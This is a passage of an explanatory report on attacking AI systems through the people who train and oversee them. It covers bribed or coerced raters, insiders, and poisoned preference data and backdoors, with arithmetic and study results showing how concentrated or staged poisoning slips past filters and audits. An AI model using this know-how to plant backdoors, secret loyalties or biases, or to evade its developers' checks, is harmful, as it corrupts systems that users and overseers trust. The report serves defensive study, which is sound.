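# Attacks on AI systems through the people who oversee them

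## Who can change what an AI system does

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to shape and check them. Paid workers compare a model's answers during training, engineers write the instructions it receives in use, managers decide whether it is ready for release, and somebody clicks "approve" before the system sends a payment or deletes a file. Each of these people holds an oversight channel, meaning any route by which a person's judgement or instruction changes what an AI system does or decides whether it may do it. These channels are meant to make AI safer and more useful, but an attacker who bribes, threatens or impersonates the right person can use them to misuse the system with little or no hacking.

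*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two academic partners, points out that the debate over human oversight has mostly been about whether it works, and hardly at all about whether someone could attack it. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, so there will be more of it to attack. In the paper's diagram of a typical arrangement, the overseer has the most connections, receiving monitoring data from the AI system, complaints from users, instructions from management and guidelines from an advisory board, and sending interventions back to the system.

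### From training to use

A large language model starts as a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the program on an enormous collection of text. Staff choose the sources and write the filters that remove junk. Outsiders can also influence this stage by planting poisoned data (material meant to change a model's behaviour without authorisation) on public websites. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as "spray and pray", since the outsider cannot tell whether the text will survive the filters. Someone inside the company can read the filters beforehand to see what they would remove.

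The second stage, post-training, uses human opinion directly to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers pay people, called raters, to write or judge AI outputs for training. Raters first write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare answers the model produces. For example, if a user asks about a sore knee and the model produces two replies, a rater might check both against the developer's guidelines and mark the second as better, which creates one item of preference data.

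Training involves far more answers than people could read, so the developer builds a second model, called the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It learns from the preference data to score any answer, and training adjusts its scores until the answers that raters preferred mostly score higher. Usually, a gap of one point between two answers stands for a roughly 73 per cent chance that a rater would pick the higher-scoring one, and a gap of three points for about 95 per cent. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

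Raters influence the finished system indirectly, through a reward model that generalises from their judgements. One odd judgement among many thousands has almost no effect, but the reward model may learn a consistent bias as part of what makes a good answer and apply it to questions that no rater saw. Some methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the preference data. Developers also use AI graders that mark answers against written principles, which shifts influence from the many raters to the few employees who write the principles.

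Nearly all of this material is private, so tampering with it generally requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less strictly than text from the web, because they expect attackers on the internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff. The one exception to the need for inside access is when a developer trains on ordinary users' thumbs-up ratings, which a patient group of users could in principle use to shift the model's behaviour.

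Decisions get faster once training ends. Outside evaluators, organisations independent of the developer, get access to test its models or safeguards and report what they find. A few people then approve the release or hold it back. An engineer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's message. Changing it alters every conversation at once without any training, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Operators, the companies or people who run the system for others, add their own instructions and decide which tools and accounts it may use. Finally, the user who watches an AI agent at work allows or refuses each sensitive step.

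| Who holds the channel | What they can change | How soon it takes effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Which kinds of answer the training rewards, and the examples the model imitates | Weeks or months, at the next training run that uses their work | Quality checkers who compare raters with one another; hardly anyone after that |
| Staff who choose data and write guidelines | What the model learns from, and the standard that raters and AI graders apply | Weeks or months | Colleagues who review the data or the text; perhaps testers of the finished model |
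| Engineers who edit system prompts and settings | Standing instructions for every conversation | Minutes to hours | A reviewer, if the company requires one; users, if the change shows |
| People who approve a release | Whether a model or update reaches the public, and with which safeguards | As soon as the release goes out | Colleagues who know the test results |
| Outside evaluators | What the developer, regulators and public believe about the model | Days to months, through other people's decisions | Anyone who repeats the tests |
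| Operators | Instructions, tools and permissions within their own product | Minutes | Their staff and customers; the developer only if it monitors use |
| Users who approve an agent's actions | Whether a single action goes ahead | Seconds | Often nobody, until the action has consequences |

These times are typical and vary between companies. Changes made through the quick channels are usually easy to reverse, since an engineer can restore yesterday's system prompt in minutes. Behaviour introduced through training has to be found first, and removing it may need another training run. Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned data leaves no obvious fingerprint in the finished model, whereas security tools can flag an altered line of ordinary code. Approvals of an agent's actions are an exception, because they take effect in seconds but a payment may not be recoverable.

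The channels can also work together. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, and Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious system prompt could supply that cue. Most of these people also have managers who can tell them what to do. Ditz and colleagues give "superiors" the highest level of privilege in their model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

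### Why security work has concentrated on theft

An integrity attack is an unauthorised change to how a system behaves, whereas stealing the system's secrets is an attack on confidentiality. An engineer who copies a model's weights for a rival gives the rival a copy but leaves the company's own model unchanged. If the engineer instead adds doctored examples to the training data, the company ends up with a different model without knowing it, and its customers continue to trust it.

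Most of the detailed security guidance deals with theft. The standard reference, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, gives two reasons for focusing on model weights. The first is that the weights are the product of everything expensive about building a model. By the estimates RAND cited, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The second is that weights are comparatively easy to guard, because they fill terabytes and few employees need to read them in full. A model's design is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it, and much of the training data is already public. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, also identifies weights as a good target for protection.

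Both reasons hold for theft, but neither applies well to raters, who never touch the weights, or to a system prompt, which is a few pages of text. RAND acknowledged that integrity matters but put it outside the study's scope, and left data poisoning off its list of 38 attack methods. Banerjee and Aarne add an institutional explanation. Companies have a financial incentive to protect availability because they lose revenue when a service goes down, and RAND's framework covers confidentiality, but nobody had drawn up an equivalent framework for integrity.

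Some of the work on model theft also applies to tampering. RAND's list of methods includes bribes, extortion and the placement of job candidates, and an insider whom a spy has recruited to copy a model might alter it instead. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible such human methods are, though they generally agreed that insiders are a serious source of risk. Detection methods carry over poorly, because a security team can look for the traces left by moving terabytes of data, while a dishonest preference between two answers looks like any other preference.

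### Insiders, and three ways to use them

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems or information, whether an employee, contractor or partner. The usual definition of insider threat comes from the US National Insider Threat Task Force. The US government's *National Insider Threat Policy* (2012) defines it as the threat that an insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. *Insider Threat Mitigation* gives the Task Force's wording for organisations in general, which refers to harm to the organisation instead. Neither version requires malice. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) says the definition covers people who believe that what they are doing is right or harmless.

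In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) reserve "insider" for someone who betrays trust. They complain that the definition Britain's personnel security authority adopted in 2023 is so broad that literally everyone is an insider. Their complaint is fair if the aim is to count traitors, but the broad sense works better for oversight channels because an attacker can use someone who hasn't betrayed anyone's trust.

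Attackers have three main routes through an overseer: bribery, coercion and impersonation. A bribed person knows what is going on and consents, for money or some other benefit. A coerced person also knows, but complies under threat. An impersonated person takes no part, because the attacker has stolen a password or copied a voice and acts in that person's name. Ditz and colleagues connect these routes to conditions for effective oversight. In their account, bribery attacks the overseer's intentions and coercion attacks their self-control. They also file stolen credentials under self-control, because the system records the attacker's actions as the overseer's. This seems a little strained, since the victim may be unaware of the attack, but it does highlight that the log will identify the wrong person.

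The distinction matters in practice. Better login checks can stop an impersonator but not a bribed employee, who logs in legitimately. A coerced employee may well want to report the threat if there is a safe way to do it, while a bribed one has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Impersonation often involves a second victim. If a caller poses as a manager and persuades an engineer to change a setting, the manager has done nothing, and the engineer, who acted in good faith, is an unwitting insider under the Task Force's definition.

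Insiders can also do damage without working for an attacker. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists personal grievance and misguided ideology, alongside espionage, among the motives of staff who might maliciously modify a company's models. Someone acting on conviction has no paymaster to trace and may see the change as a correction. Insiders can also do damage through carelessness. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates negligence, where a person knows the rules and ignores them, from accident. A rater who clicks through comparisons without reading them is negligent in this sense, and so is a user who approves every request an agent makes.

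### Which attackers seem likely

Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among the possible attackers. States have strategic motives, large budgets, stocks of undisclosed software flaws and a record of sabotaging industrial control systems, but the risk of exposure and retaliation restrains them. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely attackers. The prospect of prosecution deters insiders, but those who do act already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Terrorist groups are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because their limited skills confine them to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth candidate, AI agents with goals of their own, is a separate problem from corrupted people. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because they think tampering with a model takes too much skill and pays less than ransomware or data theft. They concede in a note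 that someone might bias the models that financial firms rely on and trade ahead of the effect, but they think the scheme is too uncertain to be worth the trouble.

This ranking reflects expert judgement, not a count of cases. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real-world attack fits it poorly because the attacker was not a state, insider or terrorist. A lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor by planting text in public code repositories.

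The doubt about criminals is the weakest part, because it rests on the cost of corrupting a model's training, and many of the attacks in the table above involve no training. Someone who bribes the clerk who approves an agent's payments is committing ordinary fraud, with the usual returns. Ditz and colleagues name criminals seeking ransom as likely attackers of human oversight, and Delaney and colleagues mention criminal organisations as possible partners of an insider. CISA reports that when insiders collude with outsiders, cybercriminals have frequently recruited them, for purposes including fraud and theft of intellectual property. That experience comes from other industries, where the insider sells access to something that criminals can turn into cash. It should apply well to an agent with a company credit card but poorly to a rater who compares answers about knee pain.

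Listing states and insiders separately also hides how they can work together, as Banerjee and Aarne note. Martin and Mercer consider the most potentially harmful insiders to be those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or an organised crime group. In such cases, an insider's own motives may matter less than who has approached them.

Banerjee's emphasis has since shifted to the leadership of AI companies and to states, which are the greatest concern in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026. The post has a narrower subject, secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in a model to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems and bypass the monitoring, and Banerjee expects them to be among the last whose jobs AI takes over. A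 researcher working alone would probably find it too hard to install a secret loyalty without a great deal of help from AI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into openly available models in forms that tests of the models' answers alone don't detect. Banerjee takes some comfort from the small number of people whom a secret loyalty might plausibly serve, perhaps 25 who deserve close attention, or 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider. The group an attacker might use to install one is larger because it also includes raters at contracting firms, who can number in the thousands.

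## What dishonest ratings can do to a trained model

A corrupt rater can do little except mark the worse answer as better. The effect on the finished system depends on how training combines many thousands of judgements into one score. Reward models usually combine them with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### How a score absorbs bad labels

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

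P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are the scores the reward model gives them, and P is the probability that a rater picks a. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. P depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, P is σ(0) = 0.5, so the rater is equally likely to pick either answer.

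Training sets the scores by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

N is the number of comparisons in the data, Σ sums over them, and ln is the natural logarithm. "Chosen" is the answer the rater marked as better and "rejected" is the other one. If the chosen answer already scores three points higher, the comparison adds only about 0.05 to the sum. If it scores three points lower, the comparison adds about 3.05, and training pushes the scores towards the rater's view regardless of who gave the label or why.

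When raters make the same sort of comparison many times, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability that an answer is preferred equals the share of labels favouring it. If that share is s, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is ln(s/(1 − s)).

Suppose users ask for something dangerous, and raters compare a safe answer with an unsafe one. Honest raters prefer the safe answer 90 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. If corrupt raters, who always pick the unsafe answer, supply 10 per cent of the labels, spread evenly across all prompts, the safe answer's share falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent and the gap to about 1.45. The safe answer is still preferred, but less strongly.

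Suppose instead that the corrupt raters supply 60 per cent of the labels on one rare kind of prompt. The safe share there is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent, the gap is about −0.58, and the reward model now scores the unsafe answer higher. If those prompts make up 1 per cent of the data, the corrupt labels are only 0.6 per cent of the total, far below the 10 per cent that failed to reverse anything. In this example, the preference reverses once corrupt raters supply more than four-ninths, or about 44 per cent, of the labels on that kind of prompt.

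The share of dishonest ratings on the targeted prompts therefore matters more than their share of all ratings. A backdoor is the extreme case, because only the attacker's prompts contain the cue, so there are no honest labels to outweigh the corrupt ones. The arithmetic assumes that the reward model can distinguish the rare prompts from the rest and score them separately. A real reward model also generalises from similar prompts where most raters are honest, and only experiments can show how much protection that gives.

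### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who writes some of the prompts and ranks the answers dishonestly so that the finished model will drop its safety rules whenever a secret cue appears. They altered between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, then used it to train the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

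The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on clean data, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safe answer above the harmful one in 73 per cent of test pairs, with or without the cue. Altering 0.5 per cent of the data, roughly 212 comparisons, lowered that figure to 42.5 per cent when the cue was present, and altering 5 per cent lowered it to 28 per cent. On prompts without the cue, accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

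The main model was much harder to corrupt. In the second stage of training, it learned from the reward model's scores through an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which also penalises drifting too far from the starting point. The backdoor survived this stage only when at least 5 per cent of the data was dishonestly labelled, ten times the share needed to corrupt the reward model. Raters label nothing at this stage, and the model rarely earns the corrupted reward for harmful answers because it rarely writes them. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that a method designed to handle honest disagreement between raters tolerates some dishonest labels too.

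Corrupting 3 per cent of the comparisons was enough if they all concerned one topic, as the arithmetic above suggests, but the effect then spread little to other topics. Three per cent was also enough if PPO ran through the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr thought 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker, even though they had made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages.

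A third assumption was that raters write their own prompts. Raters for the Anthropic dataset did write the prompts whose answers they ranked, but many raters only choose between answers that somebody else has prepared. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the rater who can change only the label as the most realistic case.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested that narrower kind of tampering, aiming to make a model give longer answers, which cost customers more because companies charge by the token. They reversed 5 per cent of the labels in a safety dataset and trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result. It gave longer answers than a cleanly trained model on 73 per cent of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. Harmful answers rose only slightly, from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent. When they picked the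 labels more or less at random, the model gave longer answers on only 57 per cent of prompts and harmful ones more often. The stronger result depends on surveying the whole dataset before choosing which labels to reverse. A data engineer could do that, but a rater working through a queue of tasks could not.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more freedom to add complete comparisons, answers included, to a dataset that developers download. The attacker wants the model to praise or criticise a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Shell or refugees. The additions came to between 1 and 5 per cent of the original data. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if at least a tenth of the model's answers carried the intended message after three rounds of training and that share was growing. Of 24 attempts on a model with 11 billion parameters,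 18 succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model mentioned the target approvingly in at least 95 per cent of its answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a tester would soon notice a chatbot that mentions Coca-Cola in nearly every answer.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also estimated that corrupting the reward model alone would be likely to succeed only if the clean main model already mentioned the target in more than about 5 per cent of its answers. This fits the trouble Rando and Tramèr had with the second stage, since ratings can strengthen something a model already does but are a poor way to teach it something it never does.

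### Newer models and training methods

These three experiments used models that are now several generations old, and training has changed since. One important change is direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method that skips the reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score r with a measure of how much more likely the model in training is to write an answer than the starting model.

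Removing the second stage, which weakened the attacks above, seems to make attacks easier. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor through DPO in 7-billion-parameter models by corrupting 0.5 per cent of the data, against the 4 to 5 per cent they cite for PPO. Achieving this with so little data required picking the most influential comparisons with the help of a model already trained on the clean data. Corrupting comparisons at random had little effect below about 4 per cent. The influential comparisons also differed from model to model, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two models, so an outsider could not reliably identify them using a substitute model. Attacks that did not rely on a cue were far harder, and even with well-chosen comparisons, about a quarter of the data had to be corrupted to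 match the effect of corrupting half of it at random.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, in sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On the smallest model, corrupting 1.5 per cent of the DPO data produced harmful answers to 93 per cent of test prompts containing the cue, and corrupting 2 per cent produced them for all such prompts. When the ratings were used to train a reward model, corrupting 5 per cent of them had almost no effect by itself, which is a better result for defenders than the one from 2023.

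The two studies' results may differ because of the step before the ratings, when the model learns by imitating good answers. Rando and Tramèr left their poisoned data in that step for simplicity, although they state that the attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned examples in the imitation step looked harmless after clean training on ratings, and bad ratings looked harmless on their own, but together they restored the backdoor in all but the smallest model. The imitation data contained as few as 90 poisoned examples. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore find nothing wrong with either. Since raters often work on both stages, one corrupt contractor might be able to poison both datasets. A round of clean DPO between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the effect.

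A model trained with DPO doesn't always fully adopt a bad preference from its training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned to make a model speak ill of AI whenever a certain subject came up. The models learned to assign higher probability to the poisoned answers, but what they wrote only partly reflected this. Theoretical results are also mixed. According to the survey of earlier work in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), one proof shows that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a great many, while another result shows that an attacker who carefully chooses which existing labels to reverse can need only a few.

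*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 widely used models and found that larger models were not always more resistant to dishonest ratings, and that the effect of size differed between model families. The other rating experiments described here used models of at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to how those systems would respond.

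Some newer training methods use no human ratings, so dishonest raters can't corrupt them. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) with rule-based rewards, the model writes several answers and a program scores them, for instance by checking a sum or running code. Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason. But a program can check only answers that are plainly right or wrong. Training a model's tone, tact and decisions to refuse requests still depends on human preferences or AI graders, and a dishonest rater would presumably target these behaviours.

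### Does the number of bad ratings matter, or their share?

Much of the recent alarm about poisoned data comes from an experiment on pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish when a cue appeared, but 100 were not. This was true even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models on example answers and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

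The result for 250 poisoned documents does not show that 250 bad ratings would corrupt any given model. A model can learn to reproduce the attacker's text from a poisoned document, but a rating only records which of two answers is better, so the model must produce the bad answer itself before training can reward it. If the ratings are first used to train a reward model, their effect must survive that step too. Honest ratings on similar prompts counteract the bad ones, whereas most ordinary web pages have nothing to do with the cue. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training afterwards.

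The direct evidence on ratings is mixed about whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning worked less well with two passes over data containing 3 per cent poison than with one pass over data containing 5 per cent, and took this as a sign that share matters more. An experiment on user votes, described below, found that number mattered more. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that share was decisive for a subtle form of poisoning in fine-tuning data, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found for cruder poison at the same stage.

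The number of raters an attacker must corrupt depends on whether the attack needs a fixed share of the comparisons or a fixed number. Suppose a developer collects a million comparisons, each taking a rater five minutes. An attack that needs 5 per cent of them would require 50,000 bad comparisons, or about two years of full-time work. If a thousand raters shared the job equally, the attacker would have to corrupt fifty of them. If 250 bad comparisons are enough whatever the size of the dataset, one rater could produce them in about three days. In either case, an employee who can edit the stored data could carry out the attack alone, and is therefore a more attractive target for a bribe than any rater.

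### Votes from ordinary users

If a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, an attacker can submit dishonest ratings without bribing anyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a single user who can write prompts and vote but cannot write the model's answers. In most tests, this user supplied 200 of the 2,000 examples used to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a method that learns from individual votes.

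The results depend heavily on the type of test. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers accepting an invented fact about an imaginary animal rose from 5 per cent to as much as 65 per cent. For false financial news, agreement rose from 34 to 81 per cent, and it still reached 73 per cent with 100 bad votes among 10,000 ordinary ones. But the false facts rarely appeared in answers to open questions, which are what users mostly ask. They appeared in 16 per cent of those answers only after the attacker had supplied half of a dataset of 10,000. With DPO in place of the vote-based method, the rates were about 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable, which is rather generous.

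Insecure code was the exception. After training, the model left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overturn its knowledge, and programmers do leave out this check in real code. This result is also their most worrying, since the programs run correctly and a hurried user may never look for the missing check.

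Commercial services may have safeguards that researchers cannot see, and one account's votes would normally be a tiny part of the total. Capping the number of votes counted from each account would reduce the risk further. The developer still has to separate hostile votes from many honest but unreliable ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback from real conversations is an unreliable signal for training. Its examples include a user who got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the answers. That user was probably enjoying the result and not thinking about training, but the praise would push the model in the same direction as an attack.

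### What filters, audits and records can catch

Dishonest ratings are hard to catch by filtering the data before training, which is the most obvious defence. If a rater reverses a label, both answers are still genuine outputs of the model and only the label is false. Searching for harmful content doesn't help either, because safety data is supposed to be full of harmful requests, as Rando and Tramèr note. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered detection ineffective against their attack because the planted answers closely resembled the originals.

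Some filters use each example's loss during training to detect poisoning, on the theory that poisoned examples are harder to learn and so have a higher loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on fine-tuning data in which 1 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48 per cent of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing half at random would.

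Draganov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on filters. They built sets of short, harmless-looking answers that made a model trained on them favour a chosen target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. One of the filters they tested was an AI model given a full description of the attack and its target. Neither it nor the others in the main comparison flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about as many as they wrongly flagged in clean data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the filtered data, still named Catholicism in 66 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourites, while a cleanly trained version almost never did. Ten other defences, including rewriting every answer, also failed to stop the effect reliably. Filters are still worth running, because the same kinds caught every example of an older, cruder attack.

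It is less clear how far this applies to raters. Draganov and colleagues poisoned the answers that the model was trained to imitate, and most of their datasets were entirely poisoned. This is closer to buying a whole dataset from a dishonest supplier than to employing a few dishonest raters among many honest ones. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

Researchers are also trying to make training less sensitive to bad labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of reversed labels, whether dishonest or careless. *SAFER* (2025) identifies the features in the reward model that drive its safety scores and uses them to pick out suspect comparisons. Either method could help against scattered errors. Concentrated errors are harder to handle, because when corrupt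 raters supply most of the labels on a subject, the honest labels look out of place.

Changes to the way a developer organises the work look more promising, and they cost little. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that no single rater controls both. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the answers a model imitates and the ratings from separate sources. When they used a cleanly trained reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it seldom picked the promotional ones until these made up the majority. Sanderson and colleagues' findings about combined attacks also suggest that this separation helps. A developer can also give several raters the same comparison, though this check only works if they are not all working for the same person.

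A developer can also audit the finished model, though this works better against a general bias than against a backdoor. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly, an AI judge flagged the plainly biased model in every test. It also flagged a clean model in 30 per cent of tests, so a positive result is only a reason to investigate. Direct questioning did much worse on models whose bias appeared only with a cue, and an automated auditing tool called Petri barely distinguished any of the poisoned models from clean ones. Fu and colleagues found that poisoned models also reacted to cues that weren't in the poisoned data, so auditors may not need to guess the exact cue.

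Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend them alongside filters and model audits, and consider all of these defences underdeveloped. The records won't reveal that a rater was bribed, because a bribed rater's labels arrive through the proper route under the right name. They can show that a label changed after the rater submitted it, provided the person who changed it couldn't also edit the records. If an audit or a tip-off later casts doubt on one rater or supplier, the developer can use the records to find everything that source contributed, remove it and train again. Without them, the developer has to either discard the whole dataset or keep using a model that may be compromised.

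## What is known about the contractors who rate AI outputs

AI developers seldom employ their raters directly. They buy ratings from data-labelling vendors, which recruit the workers and sometimes subcontract part of the job, so developers usually have to trust others to know who is doing the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes outsourcing firms that manage this work for large technology companies and face accusations of underpayment and wage theft. It reports that John, a man in Brighton about to start a PhD in literature, saw an online advertisement for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI.

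### Numbers, pay and turnover

Published headcounts range from hundreds to more than 900,000 because they measure different things. The European privacy group noyb, in its statement *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts and rank answers for customers such as Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of them are probably registered but don't work regularly. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Later that month, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox cited an internal document that put some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand contractors.

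Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and they generated about 133 million exchanges with its models, or about 2,700 each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the figures only because the company had left some safety filters off for this traffic. The 50,000 includes everyone who had access during the period, so fewer may have been working at any one time. Some were also red-teaming (attacking the model on purpose to find its weaknesses), so not all of them were strictly raters.

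Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a union survey of 160 US data workers at the lower-paid end of the market, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent received pay for that time. Someone who waits eight unpaid hours on top of a median week earns less than $12 an hour. The union campaigns for these workers, and its sample includes people who rate search results, so the survey is only a rough guide to those who compare chatbot answers. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, calls its workers experts, and they may well earn more.

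The turnover rate is unclear. One contractor told Cox that people lose their places for using AI "all the time", which suggests a steady stream of replacements. If vendors are always recruiting, an attacker may find it simpler to apply for the job than to bribe someone who already has it. Anthropic left the vetting to its vendors, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic admitting that many of them had no screening able to stop even the less sophisticated people it worries about in connection with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have found a red-teaming job at one of those vendors.

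The vendor may have divided interests. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing a Reuters report, puts Meta's stake in Scale AI at 49 per cent, so Meta's rivals are buying ratings from a company that Meta nearly half owns. This conflict of interest gives those customers a good reason to ask who at the vendor can edit their data, though it isn't evidence of tampering.

### Shortcuts, sabotage and stolen access

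The best-supported kind of misconduct is laziness. Some raters have a chatbot make the judgements that vendors pay them to make themselves. Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said colleagues had lost their jobs over it, and one showed him what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That contractor said they "just needed a little boost" and had not enjoyed the job. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

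Consulting a chatbot to rate outputs is negligence in CISA's sense, but it still matters for security because the developer believes it has bought many separate human opinions. If a hundred raters consult the same chatbot, its biases enter the data a hundred times without anybody conspiring.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and picked at random, and sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer, because they wanted to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. The only evidence for this is the contractor's own anonymous account, which doesn't show that any model changed.

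The doubt is reasonable on a large project. In the earlier example of safe and unsafe answers, if one rater in 300 always picked the unsafe answer, the gap between the two scores would shrink from 2.20 to 2.16, or only to 2.18 if that rater picked at random. But on a small specialist project, the same person might be one rater in ten and have a much larger effect. The confession does establish that a rater who wanted to do harm had the access to try, apparently on more than one company's models, and kept getting work.

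Raters have also used their position to gain access beyond their assigned tasks. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model directly. Access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic ended the access the day it found out, and reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, thezvi (2026) worries most that the contractors used the key for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. That would be theft rather than an integrity attack, but Anthropic's own checks had not caught what the contractors were doing.

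Guidelines also leak. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, real user prompts and the rating system from Project Lily. The documents he obtained for the later article included advice to reviewers not to tell workers why they suspected them of using AI, in case the workers learned to hide it. In both cases the public learned something that OpenAI's users would probably want to know. But a vendor has to assume that a determined attacker could get the same documents, and a check that relies on secret criteria won't work for long in a workforce of ten thousand.

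The raters in these articles were acting for their own reasons, so their cases are better evidence about access than about bribery. A bribed rater would have the same access but a more consistent goal, and would have a reason to behave well on every task the briber didn't care about. That would make them harder to catch than someone who clicks at random.

### What each check can catch

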